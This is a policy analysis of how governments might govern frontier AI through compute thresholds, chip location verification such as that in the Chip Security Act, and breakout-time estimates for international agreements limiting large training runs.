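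Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU rule applies to anyone who offers a model on the European market, so a developer can't avoid it by training abroad. But officials rely largely on the developer's own count of operations. To check that count, they would need records from the data centre, which may be in a country that won't help.

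A developer could use part of an ordinary data centre to train a model that crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Large training runs often achieve about 40 percent of an H100's maximum of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a 100-day run of 10^25 operations takes about 2,900 H100s, which draw less than 4 megawatts before cooling. A 100-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000.

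Algorithmic progress, the discovery of more efficient training methods, lowers these numbers every year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development.

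Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and efficiency improves threefold a year, the lowest of those estimates.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |

The model's training run falls below the American threshold as soon as efficiency improves at all, and below the European one after a little over two years. After about three years and four months, the run needs 758 H100s, the size at which the American remote-access rule begins to apply. If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, the run would need fewer than 500 after one year.

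Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. It puts the training of Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard that should rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Barnett, however, wants thresholds to fall as methods improve.

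This disagreement is about what a threshold is for. Raising it spares smaller developers the cost of compliance, but keeping a particular ability under supervision requires lowering it, so no single number can serve both purposes for long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a worldwide pause and would let regulators revise the threshold quickly, using tests of models' abilities to help set it.

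Computation used after initial training is a separate problem for thresholds. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but not the computation a finished model uses when it reasons for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training and that none attaches duties to running a finished model (inference). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, and developers can get comparable abilities with far less computation by having a new model learn from an existing one. The same paper quotes researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

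Rules about hardware may work better for inference than rules about models. Barnett notes that if a dangerous use needs a great deal of inference, it may be practical only on large clusters. Officials could look for those clusters without knowing how much computation went into training the model.

Restricting hardware might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them, so hardware limits alone probably won't stop algorithmic progress from eroding compute thresholds. Barnett would add restrictions on research itself. These are much harder to enforce and would matter less once AI systems could do the research.

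### Whether frontier training needs one large site

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them at one site with very fast connections between them. If frontier training always needs such a site, inspectors have only a few places to watch.

In late 2025 Epoch AI judged that developers probably wouldn't need to spread training over several sites for at least two years. Training Grok 4 took about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run two years later would need about 2.5 million, and Epoch AI expected Microsoft's planned Fairwater data centre to have twice that many. A single site also needs only one set of permits and has fewer long-distance links that can fail, but training across several sites lets a developer use spare electricity wherever it finds some. Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training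 would remain the norm, though it said this was far from clear.

Construction has so far kept up with that forecast. On the same trend, the largest training run would have needed roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents by November 2026, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone had 1.475 million.

Some developers have spread the training of a model across several data centres. Google reported in December 2023 that it had done this with Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. So a single large site may be convenient for a frontier developer but not technically necessary. Neither company disclosed how much computation it used.

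Groups without a large site train with much less computing. In 2026 Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with participants connected over the internet. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total and a twentieth of the EU threshold. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups both keep publishing better methods, so the gap could narrow.

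A company that links three of its own gigawatt sites poses little problem for a regulator, because all three are visible and officials can count them together, as the November 2026 rule does for data centres that share work over a network. A run spread over several countries is harder to regulate because no single government would see all of it. Barnett is concerned about clusters that are each too small to require monitoring. Governments could respond by lowering the size at which monitoring starts or by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Either measure would mean inspecting many more places, most of them unrelated to frontier AI.

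### Whether authorities know where the chips are

American officials don't know how many restricted chips have reached China, and Nvidia's testimony to Congress in December 2026 didn't help much. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips went to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider now on the US blacklist, and did not get a number. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and records can go wrong at each sale.

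Location verification would let regulators check where a chip is after it is sold. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favours a method based on timing. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the message was sent, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server.

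For example, a server in Singapore might test whether a chip is still in Johor. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds to arrive. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, so a late reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it.

The method is accurate only to about 20 miles even under good conditions, according to CSET findings cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but often not Johor from Singapore, and certainly not one building from the next.

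In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner describes how the CSET team compared timing checks with satellite positioning, video inspections, inventory software and other methods. Only timing checks and physical inspections met all four of the team's criteria, which required results to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did, but they remain useful for following up a suspicious result.

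The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced it in May 2025. By 8 December 2026 it was part of the House's annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

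*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Options include timing checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. Nuclear inspectors already make short-notice visits for this reason.

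Industry groups opposed the bill. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In the same report, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may deploy it at that scale.

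Opponents also worry about security and trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature could give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports Nvidia's concern that foreign customers who distrust the feature may buy from other suppliers.

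By late November Nvidia had partly stopped resisting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the company will require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool covered just over 100,000 processors, less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Nvidia was likely to make in 2026 alone.

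In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that a software system for verifying location would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and considers the method's weaknesses a bigger concern than its price. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access might extract that key, and proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. This method recognised up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

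The one-year grace period also leaves a large number of chips outside the system. If the world stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips installed before the requirement starts will make up 38 percent of the total one year later and 15 percent after two. This rapid fall in their share would help an agency looking for smugglers. It would help less against a single forbidden training run, because the number of chips that nobody can locate would hardly fall, and one run needs only a small part of them.

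Timing checks might have shown whether the 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites had gone to China, but the chips that Alibaba reportedly rented in Johor would have passed those checks.

CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, which is a reasonable standard for export controls. An international agreement to limit AI would need stronger checks. Barnett argues that a chip should have to confirm its location to work, because an owner who can switch off the location check can use the chip undetected. The Chip Security Act doesn't require chips to work this way.

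### How long an agreement would hold off a party that withdrew

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country that stops complying would need to make enough material for one weapon. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year. For AI, it is the time from a party's withdrawal or first serious violation until it has trained a forbidden model. The other parties have to notice and respond within that time.

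The table gives estimated breakout times for a training run of 10^27 operations, about twice the computation used for Grok 4. As in the earlier example, the estimates are for chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| What the withdrawing party has | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| One site like Colossus 2 (1.475 million H100-equivalents) | 20 days |
| One site like Huawei's at Horinger (81,000) | About 1 year |
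| No chips, but factories with Huawei's 2026 output (880,000 a year) | About 5 months |
| No chips and no factories | 3–5 years to build a fab, then several months |

These are minimum times, because they ignore preparation and failed attempts. The third row also assumes that every new chip is running the day it leaves the factory. With only Chinese memory, including the slower kind, such a party would need about seven months.

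Slow fab construction protects an agreement only against a party that has neither chips nor fabs. The United States and China, the two countries any agreement would most need, have plenty of chips, and China has its own fabs. McGuire reports that the MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, would stop sales to China of the most advanced chip-printing machines it can still buy. That could eventually make it harder for China to expand production, but it wouldn't affect existing chips.

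Those chips would not wear out quickly either. If all production stopped tomorrow and chips lasted six years, the three-fifths of the stock that is less than a year old would still be running five years later, so an agreement would have to deal with those chips directly.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and verification, four of which set numerical limits. Three of those four also limit clusters, which implies a breakout time. The last column gives this as the time one cluster at the limit would need to complete a forbidden run at full speed.

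| Proposal | Bans training above | Limit on clusters | Fastest breakout with one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | None stated | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Monitoring above 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Ban above about 10,000 H100s | 3 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban above about 100,000 H100s | 116 days |

Real runs would take about two and a half times as long. But a government that could link ten clusters of the largest size in Aguirre's proposal would need only 12 days at full speed, so these limits depend heavily on how well training works across several sites. Colossus 2 is about fifteen times Aguirre's limit, so its owner would have to dismantle most of it or disconnect its parts.

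*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes gathering chips in monitored sites, starting with the largest clusters. The draft would require oversight above 10^22 operations, which 100,000 H100s running at full speed can perform in less than two minutes and sixteen can perform in about a week. National officials and foreign inspectors would go to the big data centres first to stop anyone from removing chips. They would install tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit how much data can leave. Owners of smaller clusters would send their chips to sites prepared beforehand, and some large sites might later move away from cities.

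The first stage looks feasible because a few very large data centres hold most of the world's AI capacity. Small clusters would be much harder to account for. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, but they are less than 0.1% of the 53 million H100-equivalents that companies may have bought by the end of 2026. So inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips, including those in military data centres that governments may refuse to open. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, but doubts that today's leaders would agree to the equivalent for AI.

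Monitoring may also reveal a withdrawal too late for other countries to respond. If the chips are on the withdrawing country's own territory, it can expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Switching the chips off in advance would delay training only by the time it takes to reconnect them. Moving them to a third country would add a much longer delay, but few governments with a large stock would accept the risk that the host might keep them. Destroying chips would be the surest way to lengthen breakout time, but also the most expensive.

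Other parties could threaten to cut off chip supplies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a system of oversight. This gives countries a good reason to join, but it is a weak deterrent against a country that needs only a few weeks with the chips it already has.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they need an agreement, by limiting how much hardware small buyers can purchase and letting them rent computing power from large data centres instead. The hardware would then stay in a few places where inspectors could later find it. American policy towards China now works against this, because the November 2026 rule restricts renting and may push some Chinese companies towards smuggled chips, which inspectors would struggle to find.
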